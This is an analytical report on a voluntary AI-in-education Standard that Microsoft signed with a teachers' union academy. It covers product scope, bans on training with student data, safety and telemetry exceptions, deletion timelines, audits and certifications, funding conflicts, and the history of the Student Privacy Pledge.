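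Some cases are easy. Microsoft announced Teach, which helps teachers prepare lessons, as one of several tools "purpose-built for education". The same announcement introduced Study and Learn, an AI agent that helps students understand concepts and practise skills. Both should qualify, as should Learning Zone, but ordinary Word, Outlook and Bing should not.

The difficult cases are Copilot Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot, a fuller assistant that can also draw on a user's files and emails. In a post about adding AI help to assignments, Microsoft calls Copilot Chat "general-purpose" and contrasts it with Study and Learn, which has its own "learning-focused" instructions. Microsoft thus comes close to admitting that Copilot Chat is outside the definition. One of the excluded categories, "workplace-assistance products", describes Microsoft 365 Copilot well.

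Microsoft, however, markets Copilot to schools. Its *Study and Learn* page promotes Microsoft 365 Copilot with the words "Meet your AI assistant for education". The company also recommends Copilot Chat to teachers for lesson plans and rubrics, and in 2025 it announced that it would open both products to students aged 13 and over.

Both products are probably still outside the Standard. It covers only products that Microsoft both designed and marketed primarily for education, and advertising a product to teachers does not change what it was designed for. A district's lawyer could cite the Standard's guiding principle of protecting students, families and educators when in doubt, but courts normally use such principles to resolve unclear wording, and the exclusion of general-purpose products is fairly clear. Microsoft could settle the question by publishing a binding list of the products the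 Standard covers.

| Product | Main use | Does the Standard cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Study and Learn | Coaching students with hints, feedback and practice | Almost certainly |
| Teach | Preparing lessons | Almost certainly |
| Learning Zone | Creating AI-powered lessons and assigning them | Almost certainly |
| Copilot Chat | Answering questions and drafting text on any subject | Probably not |
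| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The same, with access to the user's files and emails | Probably not |
| Education for Cowork | Adding education tasks to a general AI agent | Unclear |
| Word, Outlook and Bing | Writing, email and search | No, apart from any AI features made for education |

Teachers could easily enter sensitive data into a product that the Standard does not cover. Microsoft suggests using Copilot Chat to explain to parents, in plain language, the accommodations in an Individualized Education Program (IEP). An IEP is the legal plan for a child with a disability, and it contains some of the most private information a school holds. A teacher who followed the suggestion would probably be entering that information into such a product.

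District administrators can now reduce the problem for pupils by locking Copilot Chat so that it offers only Study and Learn. Study and Learn runs inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, so without the lock a pupil could move from this covered tool to an uncovered one in the same app. Microsoft says the lock was the top request from K-12 schools worldwide.

The definition includes "services or features", so the Standard can cover a feature without covering the product that contains it. An addendum to the Standard supports this reading. It exempts Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, which help students with public speaking, from the list of prohibited data practices in Principle 2. Microsoft would not have needed the exemption if it thought both were outside the Standard, yet Speaker Coach is also available in PowerPoint, a general-purpose product.

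Education for Cowork is harder to classify. It adds education skills to Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out long tasks across a staff member's email, calendar, messages and files. One skill looks for common misconceptions in exit tickets, the short answers that pupils hand in at the end of a lesson. Microsoft says the skill reports only group patterns and does not grade or rank individual learners. The skill is clearly for education, but a general-purpose agent reads the files, and the Standard has no rule for dividing the data between the two.

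The definition also leaves out AI that doesn't generate content. A system could use grades and attendance records to calculate each pupil's risk of dropping out and still fall outside it, because its output would be a prediction.

A district can avoid most of these arguments by naming the products in its own contract. The Standard has a form with a space for the product's name and version, but only the Academy and Microsoft fill it in, and it applies only to the Academy's own use.

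### What the training ban rules out

For covered products, Principle 1 prohibits Microsoft from using Covered Data to "train, fine-tune, update, benchmark, or otherwise improve any AI model". Benchmarking a model means measuring how well it performs, so Microsoft may not even test whether a new model answers pupils' old questions better than the previous one did.

The ban applies to text, audio, images, video, metadata and records of how people used the product, including data Microsoft had already collected. It also applies to Microsoft's subsidiaries, subprocessors (other companies that handle the data for Microsoft) and partners. If a district connects an outside model of its choice to a Microsoft product, the ban does not cover that model's developer.

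The ban also covers two possible workarounds. It extends to de-identified and aggregated data, so Microsoft may not strip the names from a set of essays and train on the rest. Microsoft also may not have a model write imitations of those essays and train on the imitations. It may use synthetic data, meaning artificially generated examples, only if it made them without any Covered Data.

Principle 3 goes beyond training by barring Microsoft from using Covered Data for any product development or research. Its engineers may not, for example, read pupils' conversations for ideas about a new feature, even if no model is trained on them. Microsoft may still share the data with third parties to provide the service, comply with the law or ensure the safety of minors.

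### The safety and security exception

Microsoft may use Covered Data for safety and security if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Purpose: the use must be reasonably necessary to detect, prevent, investigate or remedy harm to users or threats to the product's security. The Standard's examples include self-harm, grooming, bullying, threats of violence and unauthorised access.
2. No other use: Microsoft may not also use the data for profiling, personalisation, advertising, market research or other commercial purposes.
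3. Minimum data: Microsoft may process only as much as the purpose reasonably requires.
4. Retention: Microsoft may keep the data only as long as the purpose or the law requires, and must then delete or de-identify them.
5. Records: Microsoft must keep records that show it stayed within these limits.
6. No general improvement: Microsoft may not use the data to improve a general-purpose or generative model, except to the limited extent that it is evaluating or improving a specific safety or security tool.

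The last condition permits some training on pupils' data. Many safety tools are classifiers, AI models that sort messages into categories such as "possible self-harm" and "no concern". Microsoft may use pupils' messages to improve these classifiers.

There is a good reason to let Microsoft train classifiers on students' real messages. Teenagers use slang and dark jokes that adults don't, and a classifier trained only on invented examples might miss real warnings or report harmless remarks. But the most useful messages for training are the ones a child would least want anyone to keep. The Standard does not require Microsoft to ask the child, the parents or the district before training on a particular message.

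The Standard allows a safety tool to be part of the chatbot itself, which makes the exception harder to limit. If Microsoft used pupils' messages to train a chatbot to respond better to signs of distress, the training would change some of the same parameters that the chatbot uses to explain algebra. Nobody could cleanly separate the safety improvement from the training's other effects on the chatbot.

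Another clause limits the harm by giving Microsoft a reason to keep its safety tools separate. If the Academy asks for the annual statement on training, Microsoft must confirm that nothing it learned from Covered Data passed from safety systems into any other model or product. It could hardly sign that statement if it had put the retrained chatbot into its business products, but a standalone classifier would be much easier to defend.

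### Telemetry Data and "product improvements"

Software companies collect telemetry to learn how their products are running. A typical record might show that a feature took four seconds to respond or that an app crashed after an update. The Standard defines Telemetry Data as technical and operational data that Microsoft has de-identified so that nobody could reasonably link them to an individual student or educator.

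Microsoft may connect Telemetry Data to a particular school for security, reliability, debugging, capacity planning, monitoring and "product improvements". It may not use Telemetry Data, directly or indirectly, to train generative models, profile students, personalise AI answers for individuals, infer behaviour or support advertising and marketing.

As worded, the list of permitted purposes limits only what Microsoft may do with telemetry that it has tied to a school. If the company also removes the school's name, the only remaining limits are the prohibited uses. The bans on sale and product development do not apply to telemetry, because they protect only Covered Data. Gecker reported Microsoft as saying that the data it collects cannot be used for product development, which is right for pupils' work but too broad for telemetry.

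Principle 1 also includes the sentence "De-identification is not a loophole", but a line beneath it allows de-identified data to be used for Telemetry Data, which Microsoft may then use to improve its products.

The two provisions are easiest to reconcile if "technical and operational" limits what counts as telemetry. On this reading, the time the product took to comment on an essay is technical data, but the essay itself is not, even if Microsoft deletes the author's name. Microsoft could use telemetry to find out that a button confuses people and redesign it, but not to make a chatbot write better feedback.

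Microsoft and the Academy could still disagree about telemetry under that reading. The ban on training with Covered Data and anything derived from them applies to "any AI model", but the ban for Telemetry Data mentions only generative models. Microsoft might therefore claim that it can use telemetry to train a model that predicts server demand or decides which features to recommend. The Academy could object that telemetry from a pupil's session derives from Covered Data, so the wider ban applies. Parents are unlikely to worry about predictions of server demand, but they might worry about features being recommended to children. A district could prevent the dispute by changing "generative-model training" to "AI-model training" in its own contract.

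### One pupil's essay

Suppose a 15-year-old in an adopting district has to write about a family memory. She opens Study and Learn from the assignment and asks for help with a paragraph about an argument her parents had on holiday.

According to Microsoft, the assignment's title, instructions and supported files enter the conversation automatically, so the student doesn't have to paste them in. This would not happen if her teacher had chosen Copilot Chat instead. The education product therefore takes in more information by default, although the Standard protects that information better. Microsoft may collect only what is strictly necessary to deliver the product, which would reasonably include the assignment but not her precise location.

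Her prompt, the uploaded draft and the agent's replies are all Covered Data, which Microsoft must keep in North America or the European Union. Microsoft may process them to answer her but may not use them to improve its next model.

The agent might also save notes about her for later sessions, such as that she finds introductions difficult or that her parents argue. The Standard calls anything a product saves about a user between sessions a memory file and treats it as Covered Data. Microsoft may use the file only to serve her. She must be able to see the file, erase it permanently and turn memory off without losing access to the service. The parents of younger pupils can do this through the district.

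These rights are somewhat uncertain, because the text grants the district control "upon request" and gives pupils their rights "where applicable", without explaining when they would not apply. Principle 2 also requires a district to disable any memory feature that its retention rules or equivalent controls do not govern, but under Principle 5 the Standard places no obligations on districts. A careful administrator should still check the memory setting.

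If her account of the argument mentions a threat, a safety system may flag it. Microsoft could then keep the relevant text for an investigation and, within the limits of the exception, use it to improve the classifier. The same session could also produce telemetry about the speed of the replies or an error in loading her file, but that data should not include her paragraph.

The district decides how long to keep prompts and replies through its retention setting, and it can choose a short period. The Academy states in its form that it intends Microsoft to delete session data when each session ends, unless the Academy has chosen a longer period for a specific educational purpose. A district that wants the same protection would have to select it.

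Suppose instead that the district keeps the essay until 1 March 2027, then orders Microsoft to delete it. Microsoft has 180 days to remove it from active systems, so a working copy could remain until 28 August 2027. A legal duty to keep records, a hold for a lawsuit or the district's own retention policy could extend that deadline. On request, Microsoft must confirm in writing when it has finished.

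Under a separate limit, Microsoft must delete backups or make them "commercially unrecoverable" through purge cycles of no more than 180 days, but the text does not specify when the 180 days begin. If they begin with the district's order, the backup must also be gone by 28 August 2027. If they begin when Microsoft deletes the active copy, and Microsoft takes the full period allowed for that deletion, the backup could last until 24 February 2028, almost a year after the order.

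The second reading may be more natural, because a purge cycle usually describes how long a system keeps each backup, and Microsoft could keep making new backups while the active copy exists. "Commercially unrecoverable" is also undefined, and seems to allow for data that someone could still recover at great expense. A district can remove the doubt about timing by setting one deadline for deleting all copies, such as 180 days after its order.

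Microsoft may still keep text after the deletion deadline if it needs it for a safety investigation, and the duty to delete does not apply to Telemetry Data.

The pupil would have less protection if she had used Copilot Chat, assuming it is outside the Standard. Microsoft logs prompts and responses there, and the school's IT administrator can view them with search and audit tools. Her prompt might also trigger a Bing search for a few words based on it. Microsoft says it does not link these searches to the user's account or organisation, but Bing operates separately from Microsoft 365 and handles data differently. A search for "essay about parents arguing" would reveal little, but one that included an unusual place or event could reveal more.

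### Could anyone identify a child from de-identified data?

Details in a story can still identify a child after the name is removed. Sparks gives an example of three entries in a school's AI tool. A teacher describes her reading interventions, including one for pupils with a particular type of dyslexia. A pupil uploads an essay about a family fight during a holiday in Maine, and the writing shows signs of the same disability. Another teacher asks for help with a supportive letter to a child whose parents decided to divorce after returning from Maine. Together, these entries could reveal who the child is, that the child has dyslexia and that the parents are separating.

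The studies behind Sparks's warning did not use student data, so their results may not carry over to schools. Children have usually published less about themselves under their own names, so an outsider would have less to match an essay against. But someone who knew the school would have only a few hundred students to consider, and a teacher might recognise the holiday immediately.

The example is a strong argument against training on de-identified essays, but the Standard already forbids that. It is a weaker argument against Telemetry Data, because response times and crash reports don't contain free text like the mention of Maine. The concern about free text applies more to data from the safety exception, which Microsoft may de-identify instead of deleting when it no longer needs the data. It also applies to districts that still have older terms like Northshore's, which are less strict about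 de-identified student data.

Telemetry carries a different risk in small schools, where a record with no name can still identify a pupil. Suppose only one pupil at a rural school uses a screen reader, and Microsoft's records show that someone there used an AI feature with a screen reader at 11 pm. Any teacher at the school would know who it was. Under the Standard's definition, such a record should not count as Telemetry Data, because a person could reasonably link it to the pupil. But Microsoft would first have to notice the problem, and the Standard sets no minimum group size or de-identification test that would require it to check.

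The Federal Trade Commission has long expected companies that rely on de-identification to promise publicly not to try to re-identify people, and to require the same of anyone who receives the data. The Standard contains no such promise about Telemetry Data. Its ban on building profiles of individual users would prevent some attempts, but a district that adopts the terms would be wise to add an explicit promise against re-identification.

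### What the Standard added to Microsoft's earlier terms

Before it signed the Standard, Microsoft had promised businesses and schools that it would not use prompts, responses or the organisational data behind them to train foundation models, the large general models on which products like Copilot run. The promise appears in documentation for Microsoft 365 Copilot from when it was still called Copilot for Microsoft 365. In training material for administrators, Microsoft went slightly further, saying that Copilot does not use customer data "to train or improve its underlying AI models".

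The promises on selling data are not new either. Microsoft said in *Products provided by your organization*, a notice to people who use its software through a school or employer, that it would not sell or rent K-12 students' personal data, or use them beyond what authorised educational purposes required. The claim in its fact sheet that the commitments reflect long-held principles is therefore fair on these two points.

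The Standard mainly adds protection for more uses of data and more people. A promise not to train foundation models on prompts still allows training smaller models on them, and the Standard bans that too, except for safety tools. It also bans using Covered Data for benchmarking or to make synthetic data, and it protects teachers' data as well as students'. A district that adopts the Standard also has the ban in a contract, which Microsoft cannot change by editing a web page.

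Earlier terms for Microsoft's chatbots show why that protection is valuable. Microsoft said on its *Privacy and protections* page for Copilot with commercial data protection, a predecessor of Copilot Chat, that it discarded prompts and responses when the user closed the browser or the session timed out, but it now logs them. An older version of Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* also excluded that predecessor from the company's general data protection addendum, which sets out its duties when it handles customers' data.

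The change reduced privacy but also had benefits. Microsoft now gives Copilot Chat the same security, privacy and compliance commitments as Microsoft 365 Copilot, and a school may need logs to investigate bullying or answer a parent's request. Still, a district that approved the older chatbot because it kept nothing would need to review that decision.

The Standard's deletion terms are not clearly stronger than those some customers already had. An older Microsoft contract for a university gave the customer 90 days after a subscription ended to extract its data, before the company disabled the account and deleted the data. The Standard's 30 days for free export apply to the end of the Standard itself, not the end of a subscription. A school with the 90-day period keeps it, provided its lawyers do not replace it with 30 days when they add the new terms.

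## Who checks that Microsoft complies?

Most of Microsoft's promises about data concern what happens inside its own systems, which schools can't inspect. The Standard involves outsiders, including auditors, security testers and academic researchers, but doesn't require any of them to check whether Microsoft has trained a model on pupils' work. The main evidence on that point is Microsoft's own statement, which it gives to the Academy on request.

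Principle 5 has a passage headed "Third-Party Audits" that lists certifications Microsoft must hold or be working towards. Auditors who award these certifications assess Microsoft against each certification's own criteria, not the ten principles. According to Gecker, the AFT said the agreement requires third-party audits for compliance, which suggests more checking than this passage requires.

### What the certifications examine

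Every company that signs the Standard needs four certifications. The last three come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO):

- SOC 2 Type II: an accounting firm reports on whether a company's controls, such as its limits on who can open a database, worked over a period of months. The report always covers security, but the company chooses whether it also covers privacy.
- ISO 27001: an auditor examines how the company manages information security, including how it identifies risks and who has to deal with them.
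- ISO 27701: an auditor examines how the company manages personal data, including whether it records its reasons for using them and can carry out requests to delete them.
- ISO 42001: an auditor examines how the company manages the development and use of AI, including how it assesses possible harm to people.

A fifth, the federal government's FedRAMP authorisation for cloud services, applies only where a school's use of a product requires it. Microsoft lists the authorisation as unavailable for its education products, but this probably matters to few districts.

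The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* describes ISO 42001 as a set of requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system. Such a system consists of a company's policies, procedures and responsible staff. An auditor might ask how Microsoft assesses the risk that a chatbot will respond badly to a child who mentions self-harm, but would not normally send the chatbot a hundred such messages and judge the replies.

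The Standard leaves that testing to Microsoft. Principle 4 requires the company to evaluate its safeguards for self-harm, sexual content, violence and other high-risk topics, and to publish its products' known limitations and failure modes. The Academy's checklist includes a review of the safety controls, but only for products the Academy uses.

An ISO 27701 audit, or a SOC 2 report that includes privacy, comes closest to testing the training ban. The auditor could check whether Microsoft uses personal data only for purposes its customers have agreed to, and might look at a sample of records. But the ban also covers essays that Microsoft has stripped of names, and an auditor checking personal data would have less reason to look for those.

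General privacy audits have missed serious misuse before. The accounting firm PwC assessed Facebook's privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and found its controls effective for the two years to February 2017. During those two years, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data.

### Where Microsoft's certifications stand

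The addenda that Microsoft signed record the status of each certification. The ISO 27001 and ISO 27701 certificates for Microsoft 365 expire on 28 July 2027, more than a year before the two-year commitments end, so Microsoft will have to renew both.

Microsoft last renewed its SOC 2 report on 30 September 2025 and lists a "bridge letter through August 2026". A bridge letter is a company's own assurance that its controls have not changed materially since the auditor's last report. Microsoft's letter ran out a week before Smith signed the Standard. The gap is probably harmless, because auditors usually need some weeks to finish a report, but a district adopting the terms now should ask for the new report.

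ISO 42001 is the only one of the four that deals specifically with AI, and Microsoft does not yet have it for its educational AI products. Microsoft aims to get it by 31 December 2027, nearly 16 months into the commitments, so the certificate would be in place for about the last eight months of the term. The Standard requires a company without the certificate to pursue it and set a target date, but specifies no consequence for missing that date.

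According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the company already has the certificate, issued by Schellman Compliance, a certification body accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. An AI company can therefore get certified, but certification doesn't prove that Anthropic's products are safer for children. Each company chooses which of its systems the auditor examines, and Microsoft's note in the addenda concerns only its educational products.

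The coverage of Microsoft's other certificates also depends on which systems were chosen for the audit, because the addenda list those certificates for Microsoft 365 as a whole. Study and Learn runs inside Microsoft 365 Copilot, so it may well be covered. Learning Zone, which Sparks describes as a program Microsoft is piloting on Windows 11 devices, is less clearly covered. A district can find out by asking for each certificate's scope statement, which identifies the systems the auditor examined.

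Some entries on the same checklist involve no outside auditor. For FERPA, Microsoft points to an acknowledgement in its own data protection terms. For COPPA, it says its services "support customers' compliance" and that schools are responsible for any notice and consent the law requires. Both statements usefully explain who must do what, but a parent who saw them on a list of certifications could easily mistake them for an outside auditor's findings.

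### Who sees the results

The public can see very little of the remaining evidence, and a district can see only slightly more.

| Check | Who carries it out | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Certifications | Outside auditors | The Academy can request the reports; the public gets a list and summaries |
| Annual statement on training | A senior Microsoft officer | The Academy, on request |
| Penetration tests | Outside security testers | The Academy, in confidence |
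| Privacy impact assessments | Microsoft | People who request them and accept confidentiality terms; the text doesn't say who may ask |
| Breach notice | Microsoft | The affected customer, within 72 hours |
| Trust page | Microsoft | Anyone |
| Equity and accessibility study | Independent researchers | Anyone, after publication |

The annual statement deals with the training ban most directly. Its heading is "Annual Confirmation Required", but Microsoft only has to provide it "upon request". The Academy's yearly review checklist includes receiving the statement, so the Academy presumably intends to request it.

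A signed statement has some value because a senior officer is likely to question the engineers before signing, and a false statement would help anyone who later sued Microsoft for deception. But the officer depends on what the engineers know and report, and no outsider is required to check it.

The records behind the statement may also be incomplete. Microsoft must log its staff's access to Covered Data, but it has to keep the logs for only 180 days. An officer who signed the statement on 7 September 2027 would be vouching for the previous 12 months, but logs from before 11 March could already have been deleted. Microsoft may keep them for longer, and a district could ask it to keep them for at least a year.

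The safety exception comes with a stronger right of inspection. Microsoft's records of how it uses pupils' data for safety must be "reasonably available for review and audit", subject to confidentiality and legal privilege. An auditor with those records could check whether data collected for a self-harm classifier had been used for anything else. But the text doesn't name anyone who may carry out the audit, and the duty to maintain the records begins with the words "Upon request". Read literally, those words would let Microsoft wait for a request before it started keeping records. That would make little sense, because the company has to prove that it stayed within the exception, but a district would still do well to remove the phrase and name its own auditor.

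The penetration tests are more demanding. Outside specialists must try to break into the products and their underlying systems at least once a year. Microsoft has 30 days to fix critical and high-severity flaws and 90 days to fix medium ones, and must send the Academy a summary within 30 days of each test. It must also let outside researchers report weaknesses at any time. The tests can show whether a stranger could steal pupils' essays, but not whether Microsoft misuses the essays it already holds.

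Microsoft carries out its own privacy impact assessments, following its "standard practices". It must complete one before activating a feature that is reasonably likely to increase the risk to pupils' privacy or safety. The company therefore judges both whether a feature needs an assessment and whether it passes.

A breach notice goes to the school or district, which then has to tell families. The 72-hour notice period begins when Microsoft becomes aware of a confirmed or reasonably suspected breach, so a theft could go unreported for a year if nobody noticed it. The Standard defines a breach as unauthorised access to Covered Data, or their unauthorised disclosure, alteration or destruction. If Microsoft's own engineers trained a model on essays they had permission to open, the company could argue that no breach had occurred and it had nothing to report.

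The public trust page has a similar limit. Microsoft must list its certifications, recent audit summaries and known security incidents affecting education customers. It only has to update the page once a quarter, so an incident could be three months old before a parent reads about it there. Prohibited training might never appear unless it also involved a security incident or led the Academy to remove Microsoft from the Standard.

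### The equity and accessibility study

The outside researchers who study fairness will have much more freedom than the auditors. Under Principle 8, Microsoft must within 12 months fund an independent, peer-reviewed analysis of how AI products used in schools perform across different groups of students. The Academy or an independent academic institution chooses the researchers, who control the questions, methods, conclusions and publication. Microsoft's data scientists may advise them, but the company may not select or remove researchers, or "influence, limit, delay, edit, suppress, or prevent" their work.

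Companies that pay for research often keep a right to review it before publication, and sometimes to delay it. Microsoft has given up both rights. If the study it is funding finds that its products work badly for children with disabilities, its competitors will be able to quote that finding.

The study could also test a promise that Microsoft otherwise checks for itself. The company says it will not release a tool that works materially worse for students of colour, students with disabilities or English learners unless it discloses the problem and presents a plan to fix it. Researchers would not need any pupil's data, because they could write pairs of essays that make the same argument equally well, one with grammatical errors typical of English learners, and compare the feedback each essay gets.

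Classroom use would be harder to study. The clause does not require Microsoft to share Covered Data, and it limits the researchers to sources such as public datasets, properly authorised studies, aggregate findings and synthetic data. This protects pupils' privacy, but the researchers may have to recruit schools and obtain permission themselves to learn how children use a product.

The deadline, twelve months from signature, is 7 September 2027, nine months after Microsoft published its family guide. The clause most naturally reads as a deadline for providing the money. Peer review can easily take another year, and the results might not appear until the two-year commitments are about to end or have ended. The text also sets no minimum budget. A small grant might pay for a review of existing research, but not for tests of several products in several languages.

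### Can the Academy check a company that funds it?

The Academy can ask for most of the evidence that the public never sees, so oversight depends heavily on how thoroughly it investigates. Microsoft is also the Academy's largest known funder. *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25*, a critical blog post compiled for union members, cites the *New York Times* on how the companies divided the $23 million. Microsoft promised $12.5 million and OpenAI $10 million, both over five years, and Anthropic promised $500,000 for 2025. The Academy can therefore expect an average of $2.5 million a year from Microsoft, which it may have to expel.

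The post dates from 2025, before the Academy had any role in enforcing a standard, and its objections matter more now that the Academy has one. Its author complains that the public has not seen the union's contracts with technology companies or a full account of the money. Without the contracts, outsiders cannot tell whether Microsoft could stop paying if the Academy revoked its participation.

The author also traces the idea for the Academy to the head of Bloomberg Beta, a venture fund that invests in machine-learning startups. He was the only publicly named board member at the time, though he was a dues-paying member of an AFT local. The author wants the AFT to refuse all donations from education technology companies, and argues that it can afford to. In the year to July 2024, the union collected $220 million in dues and ran a $3 million surplus.

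Those figures also make the union look less dependent on Microsoft. The company's average yearly contribution is about 1% of what members pay in dues, so the AFT could replace it. The Academy, a separate body with a much smaller budget, would probably need the union's help to survive if Microsoft stopped contributing.

Weingarten had defended such partnerships at a labour conference on technology in January 2024. The post quotes her as saying that education technology companies had tried to replace teachers and failed, and then "realized to make money, they had to actually work with educators". She wanted unions to have a say in how companies design their tools, even if that meant working with people they disliked. The AFT press release on the Standard likewise describes the Academy as "led by educators".

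This is a good argument for negotiating with Microsoft, and the Standard is evidence that negotiation can work. It is a weaker argument for taking Microsoft's money, since a union with 1.8 million members could probably get a meeting without it. Both sides could celebrate the agreement, but a finding that Microsoft had broken it would embarrass both the company and the union leaders who called it "iron-clad". The Academy would therefore have a reason to settle violations quietly even if Microsoft had never funded it.

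The Academy may also lack the staff to check compliance. It exists to train teachers, and reading a penetration test or a SOC 2 report takes different skills. The Standard gives the job to a Privacy Officer, who must complete a 25-item checklist before the Academy uses a product with live data. The published text leaves the officer's name blank, although the two sides had 90 days to fill it in. The checklist covers only the Academy's own use of Microsoft's products, so a district that adopts the terms cannot assume anyone has done this work for it.

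The Academy could address some of these doubts fairly easily by publishing its funding contracts and each annual statement, and by asking people with no financial tie to Microsoft to decide whether a breach has occurred. The Standard does not require any of this, but its terms do not appear to prevent the Academy from publishing the statements.

### Proposals for outside oversight

Other proposals would have states do more of the checking. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* recommends a review before a school buys a high-risk AI system. The district would record the product's error rates, who had tested it and whether the testers had a financial interest in the sale. A SOC 2 certificate would count only as evidence of cybersecurity, one of many items in the review.

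The memo points to two failures. Los Angeles hired an education technology startup that misused student data, and an AI security camera system at a Baltimore County school mistook a bag of chips for a gun. A security certificate would not have shown that the camera system made such mistakes, but an independent test of its error rate might have.

Under the memo's plan, districts would also publish an impact assessment before acquiring a high-risk system, with a two- or three-page summary for parents. Contracts would give districts the right to an independent audit, and approval would lapse after three years unless the evidence supported renewal. After a serious incident, districts would notify affected families and the state education department within, for example, 48 to 72 hours. By contrast, Microsoft keeps its impact assessments confidential and has to notify only the customer of a breach.

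These rules would not cover everything the Standard does. The memo reserves its strictest checks for AI that influences decisions such as discipline, grading or special education placement, or that processes highly sensitive data. An ordinary homework helper might fall outside that category, even if children used it every day. The plan would also create a lot of work for districts, and the memo acknowledges that many lack the expertise to do it. It proposes that states provide training and templates, and keep an optional list of vendors whose products they have reviewed.

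New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the country, plan to audit their AI tools and their contracts with technology suppliers, Gecker reports, looking mainly at privacy, openness and accountability. Their size lets them press a supplier for answers that a small district would not get, and other districts could use their findings if they publish them. But their auditors could examine contracts and settings much more easily than the systems in which Microsoft trains its models.

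A regulator could go further. The FTC can already compel a company to hand over documents when it investigates possible deception or a breach of COPPA. But it usually starts investigating after a complaint or a news report, whereas bank examiners visit routinely, without waiting for evidence of wrongdoing. In early December, according to Keierleber, 39 Democrats in Washington asked federal regulators to investigate Google's treatment of districts that had turned down its AI features. Their letter followed a public dispute, but if a company secretly trained AI on pupils' work, there might never be a dispute to prompt an investigation.

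Routine inspection of education technology companies would probably need a new law and an agency with enough engineers to carry it out. When Anthropic joined the Standard in November, Weingarten told Modan that she hoped its safeguards would one day be "embedded in law". Inspectors could also check whether products work as advertised. Vance told Klein (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI*, that companies should "not exaggerate what AI can and cannot do".

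Microsoft and the Academy could add a direct test of the training ban without waiting for Congress. Accounting firms already examine specific claims that companies make, and one could examine the annual statement. The firm's staff could trace the sources of data in a sample of training runs and check whether they include systems that hold pupils' work. Microsoft would have to pay for the work and give outsiders access to sensitive systems, but it could bind them to confidentiality, as companies normally do with auditors. It could then publish the firm's conclusion on the trust page for districts and parents to read.

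## Have voluntary promises by technology companies protected students?

Microsoft made public promises about pupils' data long before it signed the Standard. In October 2014 it was one of the first companies to sign the Student Privacy Pledge. The Pledge is probably the best known of the earlier industry-led efforts that Amelia Vance alluded to when she spoke to Keierleber. Vance used to be a vice president at the Future of Privacy Forum, the nonprofit that helped write the Pledge and kept the list of signatories.

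Almost 500 companies, including Google, eventually signed the Pledge, so it is a rough test of Josh Golin's claim that safety provisions work only if all AI companies take part, especially the largest.

### What companies promised in 2014

Technology companies help fund the Forum, and its co-author, the Software & Information Industry Association, is a trade body for such companies. Molnar (2014) reported in *Student-Privacy Pledge for Ed-Tech Providers Draws Praise, Criticism* that thirteen companies and one nonprofit signed at the start. The pledge had six "do's" and six "don'ts". Signatories promised not to sell pupils' personal information, use it to target advertising at them or build profiles of them for anything but education. They also promised to keep the data secure, help parents see and correct it, and hold their own suppliers to the same rules.

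Schools were not parties to the Pledge and could not enforce it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025), a short history of the scheme, enforcement was up to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general, who can sue a company for deception if it breaks a public promise. Government enforcement is part of what Golin wants, but the Pledge gave parents no right to sue companies that broke it.

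Much of what companies promised was already required by law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Student Privacy Pledge Signatories* describes the commitments as intended to "concisely detail existing federal law and regulatory guidance". A law-abiding company could sign without changing much, which may explain why the Pledge had more than 300 signatories within two years and eventually reached 498. Google did not sign at first, but joined in January 2015 after President Obama had publicly backed the Pledge.

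The Data Quality Campaign (2014), a nonprofit that promotes the use of data in education, welcomed the Pledge the day it launched. Its director, Aimee Rogstad Guidera, argued that schools would not use data effectively unless people trusted that the data were safe. Some advocacy groups immediately doubted that companies could regulate themselves.

In *Pledge Reflects Ed-Tech Leaders' Concern for Student-Data Privacy*, Schneiderman and Polonetsky (2015) defended the pledge on behalf of the two organisations that had written it. They cited praise from parent groups and school boards, and argued that schools must be able to "unleash the full potential of data-driven technologies". Justin Spelhaug of Microsoft argued similarly 11 years later, telling Keierleber that AI was "moving faster than the trust that we need to build". All three hoped that privacy promises would make schools more comfortable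 with new technology, but a parent like Kelly Clancy would not consider that a benefit.

### What the Pledge left out

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued two years after the Pledge's launch that loopholes kept it from protecting student data. The Pledge's definitions covered only services that a company had designed and marketed for schools, which left out general-audience software even if a school gave it to every pupil.

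EFF had already tried to use the Pledge against Google. In December 2015 it complained to the FTC that Google was collecting the browsing history of pupils who used school Chromebooks, through Chrome's feature for syncing the browser across devices, and using the data for its own purposes. Google replied that it removed information about individuals before using the data to improve its services. Polonetsky, whose organisation ran the Pledge, sided with Google. The FTC never announced a case, so the public never learned whether the FTC thought Google had broken the Pledge.

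The Standard too covers products designed and marketed for education and excludes general-purpose ones, so a company could still argue that a web browser is not an educational product. For the products it covers, the Standard is much stricter, because it bans training AI on pupils' work even after a company has removed the names. But it lets companies use de-identified technical data to improve their products, as Google said it was doing in 2015.

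*Edtech's 'Privacy Pledge' Is Going Away* (Mollenkamp, 2025) reported that the Forum revised the Pledge in 2020 to protect more kinds of data and to require companies to build privacy and security into the design of their products. Ferrari (2021), writing for EFF, thought the new version still had numerous loopholes and gave schools and families "false assurance".

### Illuminate, PowerSchool and Edmodo

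The Forum first removed a signatory, Illuminate Education, in August 2022, almost eight years after the pledge launched. Illuminate's software held pupils' grades, attendance and other records, and a breach had exposed the data of about 820,000 current and former pupils in New York City alone. The Forum also referred Illuminate to the FTC and state attorneys general, according to THE Journal's *Illuminate Education Booted from Student Privacy Pledge* (2022).

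Sanctions came slowly, and by then the Pledge no longer existed. In November 2025 Illuminate agreed to pay $5.1 million to New York, California and Connecticut. A month later the FTC announced an order requiring the company to improve its security.

The Future of Privacy Forum removed PowerSchool, one of the largest suppliers of student record systems, from the Student Privacy Pledge in 2025 after a hacker stole personal information about students and teachers. In *FPF Removes PowerSchool from Student Privacy Pledge*, the Forum said it had reviewed the available facts and tried several times to get more information from the company.

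In 2023 the FTC obtained a $6 million penalty against a third signatory, the classroom messaging service Edmodo, for using children's data for advertising, but suspended it because Edmodo could not pay. The FTC relied on COPPA, the federal law on young children's data, which would have applied even if Edmodo had never signed the Pledge.

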